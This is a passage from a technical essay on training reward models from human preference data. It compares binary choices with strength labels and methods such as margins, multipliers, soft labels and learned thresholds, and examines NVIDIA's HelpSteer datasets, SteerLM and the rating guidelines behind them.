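These results fit the argument, since cardinal DPO did no better overall but did better on pairs that mattered more and worse on style. The differences are small, though, and random guessing would score 50% on the pairwise measures. The differences also depend on a setting that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a looser limit, cardinal DPO scored 65% on all pairs and ordinary DPO scored 50%, but both scored 34% with a tighter one. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error, so these figures are weak evidence about how much real amounts help.

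### The reply from choice frequencies

Defenders of binary choice can answer that how often raters choose each response already shows how strongly they prefer it. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each comparison reveals a fixed preference and would give the same answer if repeated. If choices are partly random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, two groups who weigh medical accuracy and spelling differently would choose each response at different rates, so a developer could tell their datasets apart.

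Whitfill and Slocum therefore need a separate argument that how often raters prefer a response doesn't measure how important the improvement is. They compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerously wrong health advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both improvements about the same large score gap.

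This example is hard to answer, because collecting more choices or pooling similar pairs only confirms that the frequencies are the same. A defender of binary choice could say that such pairs are rare, or that developers can deal with dangerous errors separately, as Meta did by training a second reward model for safety. A separate safety model would protect against the worst trade-offs, but not against a model getting better at spelling while becoming less accurate about ordinary facts.

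The paper's statistical evidence against Bradley-Terry is less persuasive. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution: they are more concentrated around the centre and have thinner tails. But Bradley-Terry uses the logistic distribution to describe the randomness in choices about one pair. Their chart of amounts mostly reflects how true gaps vary across thousands of different pairs, which the model doesn't predict.

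A model trained on amounts also predicted new amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on choices. This is good evidence that the amounts contain more than noise. It is weaker evidence that choices contain little information about strength, because only the first model was trained to minimise that error. A measure such as the correlation between each model's gaps and the amounts would have been fairer.

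The experiment with three prompts doesn't test the reply either, because ordinary DPO had only one choice per prompt and so had no frequencies to use. A stronger test would collect many choices on each prompt, convert their frequencies into gaps, and check whether the totals predicted raters' overall preferences as well as the stated amounts did.

### Four ways to train on a strength label

A developer can put a numerical strength of preference directly into a loss, but has to convert a label such as "significantly better" into a number and decide how the loss will use it. Researchers have proposed four main methods for doing this, and each treats the label as a different kind of information.

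To see how they differ, suppose the reward model currently scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and the rater has given the strongest label. The "push" in the table is how fast the loss falls as the gap between the scores widens, so a larger number means training widens the gap more forcefully.

| Method | Value for the strongest label | Loss | Push | What the label means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
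| Plain Bradley-Terry | none | 0.31 | 0.27 | nothing |
| Margin | 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | a minimum gap |
| Multiplier | 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | an importance weight |
| Soft label | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 | a probability |
| Learned thresholds | top threshold at 3 (illustrative) | 2.13 | 0.88 | an interval on a hidden scale |

#### Margin

Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the reward gap $s$ inside the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(s - m)$$

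The Llama 2 paper tried two sets of margins. The larger set was 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and the smaller set was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The loss depends on the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, minus the margin. If the gap is 1 and the margin is 3, the loss is the same as if the model had favoured the wrong response by 2 points with no margin. If the margin is 1, the loss is 0.69, the same as if the model had no preference and there were no margin.

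The margin works as a soft minimum. Training pushes the gap up hard until it exceeds the margin and more gently after that, with no maximum, so a pair marked "slightly better" can end up with a gap of 10. The method raises the gap for the medical error but does not limit the gap for the spelling mistake.

Margins can also inflate scores. Suppose 75% of raters choose one kind of response over another, and every rater says "significantly better". Without a margin, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 1.1. With a margin of 3, it is lowest when they differ by 3.7, although the raters are just as divided. Meta saw a similar effect in its reward model. Margins made the model slightly more accurate but also moved its scores towards two extremes, especially when the margins were larger. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution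 of rewards.

#### Multiplier

NVIDIA moved the number outside the logarithm:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma(s)$$

In their work on HelpSteer2, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced a method that multiplies each pair's loss by 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". They compare it to sampling the strongly preferred pairs more often, since multiplying a pair's loss by 3 has the same effect on the total loss as including the pair three times. They point out that, unlike a margin, the multiplier doesn't assume that the gap between the two responses' scores should reach any particular size.

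When raters split 75% to 25% and all use the strongest label, the multiplier triples the weight of both sides, so the best gap stays at 1.1. The multiplier changes the result only when the two sides report different strengths of preference. If the majority said "much better" and the minority said "slightly better", the weighted split would be 90% to 10%, and the best gap would double to 2.2.

This method comes closest to what Whitfill and Slocum argue for, since one strong preference can outweigh two slight ones when the model can't satisfy all three. However, the weights apply only while the reward model is training. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant using only the reward model's scores. If every rater prefers the correctly spelled response, the reward model can still learn a large score gap for spelling, and the assistant will be trained on that gap. DPO avoids this problem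 because it has no separate reward model, so the weights affect the assistant directly.

The developer also chooses the 3 to 1 ratio. The labels don't show whether a "much better" response should get three times the weight of a "slightly better" one or fifty times.

#### Soft label

A soft label replaces the rater's definite choice with a probability $p$ that the chosen response is really the better one:

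$$\text{loss} = -p \log \sigma(s) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-s)$$

Apple used a loss of this kind for the models behind its Apple Intelligence features, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) reports that it worked better than Llama 2's margin. The probabilities for the four levels could be, for example, 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals $p$, so each of these probabilities implies a target for the reward gap. The targets are 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 respectively. Training reduces any gap that is above its target. If a pair marked "negligibly better" has a current gap of 1, for example, training would bring the two scores closer together. Even the strongest soft label never pushes a gap upward harder than the plain loss does. Soft labels separate strong preferences from weak ones mainly by limiting the reward gaps for weak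 ones.

The probabilities would be easy to justify if they came from votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that raters prefer a response, and suggests averaging several binary votes to get it. Apple's method instead starts from one strength label, so it has to assume that stronger preferences are also more widely shared.

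That assumption is often reasonable. Touvron and colleagues found that Meta's raters agreed more often on pairs with clearer differences. But it fails for the spelling mistake, where the preference is slight and nearly unanimous. A soft label of 0.75 wrongly predicts how people will choose, although the smaller gap it produces may better reflect how much the mistake matters.

The probability interpretation also supports much of the case for binary choice. If a strength label only predicts how often people would choose a response, a developer could get the same information by collecting more binary choices. The label would save money, because one judgment would replace many, but it wouldn't supply the information about importance that Whitfill and Slocum want.

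Apple's raters compared responses and also graded each one for qualities such as truthfulness and conciseness. Apple used these grades as an additional signal when training its reward model. Its follow-up report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes the same combination of a preference loss and grades for single responses.

#### Learned thresholds

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that the other three methods rely on numbers that developers choose by hand, such as the margin between "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers have to tune these numbers again whenever the scale changes. The paper instead proposes ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories.

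The method assumes that a rater perceives the gap between two responses with some random error, and reports the level whose interval contains the perceived gap. Thresholds mark the boundaries between intervals, and training learns them together with the rewards. The researchers used NVIDIA's data, which has three levels of strength in each direction and a middle level for pairs whose averaged verdict is zero, so they needed six thresholds. If $t_k$ is the lower boundary of level $k$ and $t_{k+1}$ is the upper one, the probability of that label for a pair with reward gap $s$ is

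$$P(\text{level } k) = \sigma(t_{k+1} - s) - \sigma(t_k - s)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's label. Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, so that "much better" covers every perceived gap above 3. If the reward gap is 1, the probability of "much better" is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, the same as with a margin of 3.

The methods differ for the middle labels. "Better" covers perceived gaps from 1.5 to 3, and its loss is 1.35 when the reward gap is 1. If the reward gap grew to 5, this loss would rise to 2.41, because a rater who perceived such a large difference would probably have chosen a stronger label. The loss with a margin of 2 would instead fall almost to zero.

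A margin loss is the negative log probability that a rater would give *at least* this strong a label, if the thresholds were fixed at the margins. It uses the lower end of each label's interval and ignores the upper end. Afsharrad and colleagues are therefore slightly too harsh when they say that margins have no model of human labelling behind them.

When the thresholds are learned, a model that places every training pair in the correct interval can lower the loss further by scaling up all rewards and thresholds by the same factor. For a pair marked "better" with a reward gap of 2, doubling everything reduces the loss from 1.04 to 0.49 without changing the ranking. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that there is then no finite best solution. They prevent this by adding a penalty for large thresholds. Without it, the thresholds in their experiments kept growing.

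Symmetric thresholds, where "much better" requires the same gap in either direction, usually performed better than thresholds that could differ by direction. Symmetry seems natural because the order of the responses should not matter, though raters may slightly favor one position. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, the second response won 41.6% of pairs and the first 36.5%, although stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses.

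Because the thresholds adapt to the labels, the method doesn't need equal steps between levels. It can also work despite some consistent misuse of the scale. Shifting labels by one level, to imitate raters who are systematically too harsh or too lenient, barely changed the reward model's benchmark scores, even when applied to the whole training set.

Their evidence that the gaps match the labels is mixed. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. For comparison, they trained models with margins, multipliers and soft labels, then fitted thresholds to those models' reward gaps. The best of these came within one level for only 49% of pairs. Always predicting "no preference" would come within one level for about 55% of pairs in the dataset as a whole, because that share is labelled zero or "slightly better".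 The 73% is clearly better than this constant guess. The comparison models' poor results suggest that something went wrong in fitting the thresholds, so they don't show much about how much strength information the other methods capture.

Learned thresholds handle the spelling mistake well. If every rater says "slightly better", the best reward gap is 1, halfway between the thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, and further agreement doesn't increase it. The medical error gets a gap above 3. But the top interval has no upper end, so the labels don't indicate whether avoiding the error is worth three spelling corrections or 500. A developer who wanted to know would have to add levels at the top of the scale or ask raters for amounts.

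## The case for scoring each attribute separately

A strength label records how much better a response is, but not why. Wang and colleagues collected HelpSteer to address this. They argue that existing preference datasets don't specify what makes a response helpful, so models can learn to favour long responses that are no more useful. They call relying on unexplained preferences "intellectually unsatisfying" and consider it wasteful of data and computing power.

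NVIDIA had previously used Open Assistant, a dataset whose volunteer raters scored responses for quality, creativity and humour. Some responses were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long, but raters had no separate score for any of these faults. Creativity and humour also matter less outside tasks such as storytelling, and can be a drawback in formal business writing.

For HelpSteer, NVIDIA had raters score each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, as well as overall helpfulness. Wang and colleagues consider correctness and coherence essential to users' trust in any task. They include complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because people tend to prefer longer responses. These tendencies suggest that both qualities influence raters, but don't show that more of either is desirable.

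### Collecting the ratings

NVIDIA began with 10,459 prompts. Its contractor Scale AI wrote about half of them, and the rest came from templates. Many included a passage to summarise, rewrite or search for information, because models trained on Open Assistant had done poorly at such tasks. One of NVIDIA's models then wrote four responses to each prompt.

About 200 raters, all in the United States, scored the responses. They first had to pass an English assessment and complete a training course, which ended with a test on 35 sample responses. One rater scored each response, and at least two people reviewed the scores. NVIDIA then discarded ratings that failed its checks, which left 37,120 rated responses.

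Raters scored each response independently, which Wang and colleagues defend on grounds of cost. Rating $n$ responses takes $n$ judgments, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$. Four responses need 4 ratings or 6 comparisons, and ten need 10 ratings or 45 comparisons.

This overstates how much work attribute ratings save. Each HelpSteer rating consists of five scores, so four responses need 20 scores, compared with 6 choices. A rater can also rank several responses together, which gives every pairwise comparison at once. NVIDIA asked volunteers to rank three responses at a time when it tested its finished model. And if a prompt has only two responses, the rater makes one choice instead of giving two ratings. The better argument for attribute ratings is that they record more about each response.

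### What each scale requires

The table paraphrases the lowest, middle and highest of the five levels on each scale.

| Attribute | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way | Fully matches the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong, or doesn't attempt the task | Mixes correct and incorrect information | Accurate and complete, with nothing invented |
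| Coherence | Incomprehensible | A little unclear, with some contradictions or confusing passages | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Children can understand it | People who finished high school can probably understand it | An expert could have written it, in professional language |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Average length for the prompt | Especially long or detailed for the prompt |

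Raters have to infer what the user wanted to score helpfulness, which is the overall score. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) include a prompt that gives a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The response "No" scores 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same answer scores 3. Both score 4 for correctness. To score their helpfulness differently, a rater has to infer that someone who asks for a yes or no wants just that. The verbosity scores, 0 for the single word and 2 for the sentence, help show why the sentence lost a point.

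To score correctness, raters must check both the facts and whether the response covers everything the prompt asked for. Under the level definitions, a response with a minor gap but no false information can score 3, while a complete response with one minor invented detail can't score above 2. The score alone doesn't show which fault the rater found. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA added checkboxes for incorrect, irrelevant and missing information, and for failing to address a false premise in the prompt. Raters also reported their confidence in the correctness score on three levels, choosing the lowest if they couldn't verify important claims.

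Raters can judge coherence without outside knowledge, by reading carefully for contradictions, confusing logic and unclear sentences. A false answer can therefore score well on coherence. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a response that suggests eczema is a sign of a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance scores 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence.

Repetition is harder to score. NVIDIA's general definition of coherence rules it out, but none of the five level definitions mentions it. The top level of the verbosity scale also covers responses that are long because they repeat themselves. One rater might lower the coherence score for repetition, another might raise the verbosity score, and a third might do both.

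To rate complexity, raters have to imagine who could understand the response or have written it. The lower three levels describe readers, from children to people who finished high school. Level 3 describes a university student of the subject who could have written the response and would understand it, and level 4 describes an expert who could have written it. Clear explanations of difficult subjects are hard to rate this way, because a teenager might understand them but only an expert could write them. Wang and colleagues describe complexity as intellectual depth, but the instructions to raters mostly concern vocabulary and sentence structure. The HelpSteer2 guidelines make this focus clearer by calling the scale "Simple/Complex Language".

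Verbosity is length relative to what the prompt called for, so raters can't score it by counting words. For a yes-or-no question, "Yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. The same explanation might be short for a prompt that asked for an essay. Accuracy shouldn't affect the score, and the HelpSteer2 guidelines note that a wrong answer can still be succinct.

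Unlike the other attributes, complexity and verbosity have scales on which neither end is inherently better. Technical language may suit a specialist but confuse a beginner. A 4 for verbosity can mean useless repetition or valuable detail, because the definition covers both. These scores describe a response, but someone still has to decide which values to aim for.

### Predicting the scores

To build a regression reward model, NVIDIA adds a layer with five outputs to a language model, one for each attribute. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted scores $\hat{s}_k$ and the raters' scores $s_k$:

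$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\hat{s}_k-s_k)^2$$

If the raters gave a response 4 for correctness, a prediction of 3 adds 0.2 to this loss and a prediction of 2 adds 0.8. The model learns from each response without needing a second one for comparison.

Wang and colleagues argue that these scores give the model more information than a binary choice does. They also expect the verbosity output to help with the bias towards length, since the model has to learn to predict a response's verbosity separately from its quality.

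A separate verbosity output can't remove length bias from the helpfulness predictions if the raters have that bias themselves. Suppose raters give longer responses higher helpfulness scores simply because they are longer. The helpfulness predictions with the lowest squared error will then also rise with length, however well the model predicts verbosity. The written definitions may make raters less likely to do this, but the loss doesn't correct for it when they do. A developer can still use the verbosity output to check whether the responses that score highest for helpfulness are also the most verbose.

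Attribute ratings don't fully explain a helpfulness score. A rater who gives a response 1 for both helpfulness and correctness hasn't said whether the errors made it unhelpful. NVIDIA infers such links from statistical relationships across the whole dataset. A developer with only binary choices also has to infer what mattered to raters, but with much less information about each response.

### Asking an assistant for particular scores

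NVIDIA designed HelpSteer for SteerLM, a way of training an assistant on attribute scores without reinforcement learning. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *SteerLM*. They object that RLHF reduces human preferences to a single dimension and fixes those values before users see the model. A game developer might want a hostile character to give toxic replies, for example, but a reward model that always penalises toxicity doesn't allow for this.

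The original method has four steps:

1. Train a model on rated responses to predict their attribute scores.
2. Use that model to score responses in other datasets.
3. Train the assistant to write each response when given the prompt and the response's scores.
4. Have the assistant write new responses with the highest quality score requested, score them with the model from step 1, and train on them as well.

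The second step makes unrated data usable. Dong and colleagues used it to add scores to about 349,000 conversations from Anthropic's preference data. They also expected it to reduce inconsistency, because some raters are stricter than others about awarding full marks. A model that learns from many raters will tend to predict what a typical rater would give, so it can't correct mistakes that most raters make.

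In the third step, the assistant learns to predict each next word of the response, as in ordinary language-model training, but the attribute scores are part of its input. If $x$ is the prompt, $v$ the list of scores and $y$ the response, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the next word or piece of a word, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Poor responses are useful in this step because the assistant learns to associate them with low scores. After training, a user can ask for high correctness and low verbosity by putting those scores in the input.

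For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues replaced the original score predictor, which produced scores as text, with a regression model that worked better. They dropped the fourth step because it helped little.

Their demonstration gave users much more control over length than over complexity. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, while raising the requested complexity moved the average reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades. However, the reading-level formula uses the lengths of words and sentences, so it may miss differences in the ideas. When asked at low complexity what gravity is, the assistant described a force that pulls things together. At high complexity, it brought in the curvature of spacetime.

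The original method doesn't check that a response actually has the requested scores. NVIDIA addressed this in SteerLM 2.0, which it introduced with HelpSteer2. The new version uses Bayes' rule to define the responses the assistant should give when a user requests scores $a$:

$$P(y \mid a,x) \propto P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The last term is the probability that an ordinary assistant would write response $y$. The term before it is the probability that $y$ would receive the requested scores. Suppose the ordinary assistant writes a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time, and the user requests a verbosity of 4. Suppose also that the short answer has a 10% chance of receiving that score and the long one has a 90% chance. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the target is to write the long answer about 69% of the time.

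A regression reward model predicts a single score for each attribute, so NVIDIA first converts each prediction into probabilities for the five levels, with a spread that matches the training data. It then generates ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trains the assistant towards the target probabilities.

The developer still has to choose which scores to request by default. NVIDIA originally requested 4 for all five HelpSteer attributes, which treated more complex and more verbose responses as always better. Responses in HelpSteer2 were about three times as long as those in HelpSteer, and Wang and colleagues found that requesting 2 for complexity and verbosity produced better results.

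Researchers still use this kind of conditioning as a baseline. *Steerable by Design* (2026) compares a new method of controlling language models with giving the model a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels before each question.

### Who sets the weights

An assistant trained with SteerLM can take the five scores as separate inputs, but standard reinforcement learning needs a single reward. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA combined three of the scores:

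$$\text{reward} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

Complexity and verbosity have no weight, so the formula neither rewards nor penalises them directly.

Small changes in the weights can change which response wins. Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence, while response B scores 3, 4 and 4. A's reward is 6.80 and B's is 6.95, so B wins. Swapping the weights on helpfulness and correctness would make A win by the same amount.

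In this example, NVIDIA's formula also reverses the raters' overall judgment. They had already taken B's better accuracy into account when they gave A the higher helpfulness score, which is supposed to be that overall judgment. The formula ranks B higher because it counts correctness again. A developer might have good reason to do this, perhaps because raters forgive confident errors too easily, but the developer is then deciding how much priority to give accuracy.

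NVIDIA's weights are also the same for every prompt, whereas a rater making a binary choice can care about accuracy in a medical answer and style in a poem. A developer could vary the weights by type of prompt, but would need a set of weights for each type and a way to identify each prompt's type.

Ratings alone can't determine how much weight each attribute should get. Wang and colleagues used comparisons to set the weights, choosing those that best separated the better and worse responses in RewardBench, which consists of pairs with a designated winner.

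One way to avoid the problem is to use only the helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues later trained a regression model on that score alone in HelpSteer2-Preference, noting that this removes both the weighted sum and any conflict between the five training goals. It also removes much of the reason for collecting the other four scores. NVIDIA had already used helpfulness alone to turn HelpSteer2 into pairs for Direct Preference Optimization, discarding pairs with equal scores and keeping 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs.

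### Filtering by a minimum score

Developers often have a model generate many responses and keep the best for further training. Attribute scores let them set a minimum standard. A helpfulness score of 3 means "mostly helpful", whatever the prompt, so a developer can keep every response with a predicted score of at least 3. The developer might then keep all ten responses to an easy prompt and none of the ten to a hard one.

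Scores from a Bradley-Terry model have no such fixed meanings. Wang and colleagues report that their best Bradley-Terry model scored the RewardBench responses between −33.5 and 2.65. No score in that range marks the point where a response becomes good enough. A developer can still keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt, but that response may be the best of ten bad ones. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering, though they prefer Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

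A threshold represents the same quality across prompts only if raters use the scale consistently. If they grade hard prompts more leniently, a 3 means lower quality on those prompts. Predictions also average over disagreement. If half the raters would give a response 2 and the other half would give it 4, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 3, so the response passes a threshold of 3 even though half the raters would score it below that.

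### How NVIDIA changed the task

HelpSteer2 kept the five attributes but changed how raters scored them. More than 95% of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. NVIDIA collected two responses to each prompt instead of four, to reduce the mental load on raters. The two responses always came from different sources. At least three raters scored each response, and NVIDIA added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. When there were more than three ratings, NVIDIA kept the three that agreed most.

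This required about 1,000 raters, five times as many as HelpSteer, and NVIDIA excluded around half of the annotations it collected. The final dataset had 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. The original argument about cost no longer applied, because each prompt had only two responses and each response had several raters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each response took substantially more effort, but justify this by the need for more reliable scores.

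Raters also scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, whereas HelpSteer's raters judged each response on its own. NVIDIA found that this made the scores better calibrated, since a rater who thinks one response is much better can make sure its helpfulness score is much higher. This partly supports defenders of comparisons, who argue that people judge more easily when they have something to compare. Scoring responses in pairs also makes each score depend more on the other response. An average response might score 3 alongside a poor one and 2 alongside an excellent one, which would weaken the case for a fixed threshold.

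HelpSteer3 dropped the separate scores for four of the five attributes and kept the five levels of helpfulness as words. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3* that a fixed set of attributes may not be specific enough. For example, a low correctness score doesn't show where the mistake is, which matters in a response thousands of words long. Raters instead wrote 2 to 10 sentences of feedback, beginning by saying whether the response was "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful.

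NVIDIA still showed raters two responses in sequence and let them review both before finalising their feedback. Wang and colleagues say this helped raters calibrate their judgments and avoid being too harsh about minor faults. Each task still had three to five raters, and NVIDIA again kept the three whose helpfulness judgments agreed most. One advantage of written feedback is that raters who agree on the overall level can each point out a different problem.

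The change partly reflects a new purpose. NVIDIA used HelpSteer3 to train one model to criticise a response and another to revise it. Revision requires feedback on what to fix, and a correctness score of 2 provides little of that, even if it is useful for training a reward model.

But NVIDIA also left attribute scores out of HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of comparisons between the same responses, which it did collect for reward models. One of the resulting models, trained on the English comparisons, raised the original concern about length again. Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. It preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer.

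This supports NVIDIA's earlier warning that models can learn to favour length from comparisons, but it doesn't show that attribute ratings would have prevented this bias. A second model, trained on comparisons in other languages, had a smaller drop in its score on the same test, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Since both models learned from the same format, the difference must come from something else, such as the responses or the raters.

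NVIDIA later returned to judging separate qualities, but without a fixed list or a five-level scale. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a method that turns written feedback into yes-or-no principles, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable. The reward model learns to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle, and users can choose which principles to apply when they run the model. As with SteerLM, someone other than the rater decides which qualities matter.

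## Whether a strength label reports a preference or applies a rule

NVIDIA defined every level of its attribute scales, so a rater scoring correctness knows what to look for. A label such as "much better" appears more personal, because raters who choose it seem to be reporting how strongly they feel. Critics doubt that people can report this well. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, cite "metacognitive challenges" as a reason to look for preference strength in other data, such as agreement between raters. How much this objection matters depends on whether raters choose a label by judging the strength of their preference or by applying a rule.

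### Three meanings of "much better"

A rater who marks a response "much better" might like it much more than the other, be very sure that it is better, or have found a serious kind of fault in the other. These reasons would usually lead to the same label when one answer contains an obvious and dangerous medical error. The table gives invented pairs for which they lead to different labels.

| Pair | Strength of liking | Certainty | Kind of fault |
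|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers, except that one has a typo | Slightly better | Much better | Slightly better |
| Two competent poems, one of which the rater loves | Much better | Much better | Slightly better |
| Two answers that contradict each other on a fact the rater can't check | Depends on the writing | Slightly better | Much better, if the rater knew which was wrong |

Certainty is itself ambiguous. A rater may be sure which poem they like and have no idea whether anyone else would agree.

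A developer who misreads the labels will train on the wrong quantity. If raters report certainty and the developer turns their labels into margins, the pair that differs only by a typo gets the largest margin, and the reward model learns a large gap for a trivial difference. Apple's soft labels carry the opposite risk, because they are used as probabilities even if raters are reporting how much they like a response.

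### Small differences and doubt

The lowest level of Meta's scale for Llama 2, "negligibly better / unsure", combines two of these meanings. Raters could choose it because the responses were almost equally good or because they couldn't tell which was better.

Suppose a user asks whether a database command will lock a table while it runs. One answer says yes and the other says no, so one must be wrong, and following it could take a website offline. A rater who can't check the fact would have to mark the pair "unsure", the same label that two nearly identical thank-you notes would get.

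The right reward gap for the thank-you notes is close to zero. For the database answers it is large, but the rater doesn't know in which direction. Meta's margin for this level was 0, so training treated both verdicts as ordinary choices. If raters guess on many such technical pairs, their right and wrong guesses will roughly cancel out, and the reward model will learn small gaps where it needs large ones. A developer would want to send only the database answers to an expert, but can't tell the two pairs apart from the label. The reward model's accuracy on this level wouldn't separate them either, because trivial differences and guesses would both produce a result close to chance.

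Asking about doubt separately keeps it from being mistaken for a weak preference. NVIDIA did this for one attribute in HelpSteer2 by asking raters how confident they were in their correctness scores. HelpSteer2's comparison scale has no level for doubt. Raters who were unsure about a fact had to search the internet, and they could skip tasks they couldn't rate effectively, so some doubt led to missing verdicts instead of weak ones.

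NVIDIA's averaging brings another kind of uncertainty back into the label, which then depends on how far the raters agreed as well as how large a difference each one saw. Wang and colleagues took the mean of the three most similar verdicts and rounded it. If one rater says "much better" and two say "slightly better" about the same response, the mean is 1.67 and the label becomes "better", which none of them chose.

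### NVIDIA's rules for choosing a label

For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA told raters to compare responses on four criteria and to let the higher one decide when two of them conflicted:

1. **Instruction following.** This includes implicit requirements. If a user asks for a five-day surfing trip to Portugal, raters check that the response is an itinerary, that it covers five days in Portugal, and that it includes plenty of surfing. A table or file format that the user asked for also counts here.
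2. **Correctness.** Incomplete answers count as less correct. Raters should prefer a response that challenges a false premise, or one that admits uncertainty when the question has no definite answer.
3. **Formatting.** This applies when the user hasn't asked for a particular format.
4. **Clarity.** Raters should penalise irrelevant information and unnecessary length.

NVIDIA also specified when each strength label applied:

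| Label | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | No difference in instruction following or correctness, and only a minor difference in formatting or clarity, or a matter of personal preference |
| Better | One response is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate; or both have faults and one has worse faults |
| Much better | One response is correct and the other isn't; one follows all the instructions and the other doesn't; or they differ greatly in readability and formatting |

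If two responses tied on everything else, raters had to prefer the shorter one. They could use their own judgment only if the lengths were also equal.

Raters can apply most of these rules without considering how strongly they prefer one response. The label depends on which faults separate the two responses. For example, raters label a correct answer "much better" than a wrong one, but a misleading answer only "better" than a wrong one.

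NVIDIA's worked example of "much better" shows that a strength label can depend little on the rater's own priorities. The task is to list four actions that increase oxygen emission, using lower-case letters starting from d. One response uses capital letters and also recommends exercise, which consumes oxygen. The sample justification begins with the capital letters. A rater who considered them trivial would still have to count them as a failure to follow instructions.

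In another example, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The responses give 8pm and 10pm, but the answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. NVIDIA's raters had to mark the pair "Neither response is valid", even if they mildly preferred the closer answer.

NVIDIA's rules classify faults without measuring how much they matter. A correct response is rated "much better" whether its competitor gives the wrong release year for a film or the wrong dose of a medicine. The rules treat factual errors as more serious than spelling mistakes, as a developer would usually want, but NVIDIA made that decision when it wrote the guidelines. Its raters didn't say how much either kind of fault mattered, so their labels don't provide the amounts that Whitfill and Slocum want to collect.

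Because of the tie-break, raters can label a response better without preferring it. If all raters consider a pair tied and follow the rule, they all choose the shorter response, and a Bradley-Terry model would infer a large gap between the two. The label "slightly better" usefully corrects for this. The tie-break may also help explain why raters so often agreed on a winner between responses with equal helpfulness scores, since some may have agreed only about which response was shorter.

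### Where taste comes back in

The rules leave more room for judgment about formatting and readability. A difference in either can justify any of the three labels, depending on whether it is minor, clear or major. NVIDIA didn't define those words, so raters have to decide for themselves which one fits, although they can do so by examining the text instead of their own feelings.

NVIDIA's examples show how loose the boundaries between labels are. In the "slightly better" example, the preferred explanation of photosynthesis has better formatting and more facts than the other. But incomplete answers count as less correct, and a difference in correctness is supposed to rule out "slightly better". In the "better" example, both responses are sound short paragraphs on the benefits of renewable energy, and the only justification is that one "could consider" the first to be better because it has some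 additional information. That difference seems smaller than the one between the photosynthesis answers, but it gets the stronger label.

Raters are explicitly allowed to choose "slightly better" out of personal preference, and it was the final label for a third of the pairs. The label also covers minor faults, so not all of those verdicts were matters of taste, but it doesn't show which were.

Raters can disagree even about whether a response followed instructions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a HelpSteer2 prompt, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Ambiguous prompts like this played a part in 22% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements they examined, formatting in 32%, and taste in matters such as creative writing in 22%.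 These disagreements were over helpfulness scores, which had different guidelines from strength labels, so they don't measure how often taste decided a strength label. But the same raters gave both kinds of judgment in the same task, and written definitions clearly hadn't removed their tastes from the helpfulness scores.

### The reasons raters gave

NVIDIA also asked raters to justify each choice in their own words. For each of 6,618 pairs, Wang and colleagues selected one justification from a rater whose verdict matched the final label. They searched these justifications for words related to the five HelpSteer attributes, then used an NVIDIA language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, to classify whether each justification discussed each attribute.

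| Attribute | Contains a related keyword (%) | Discussed, according to the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0 | 77.5 |
| Correctness | 12.9 | 61.4 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 30.3 |
| Verbosity | 4.0 | 23.6 |
| Complexity | 0.6 | 8.0 |

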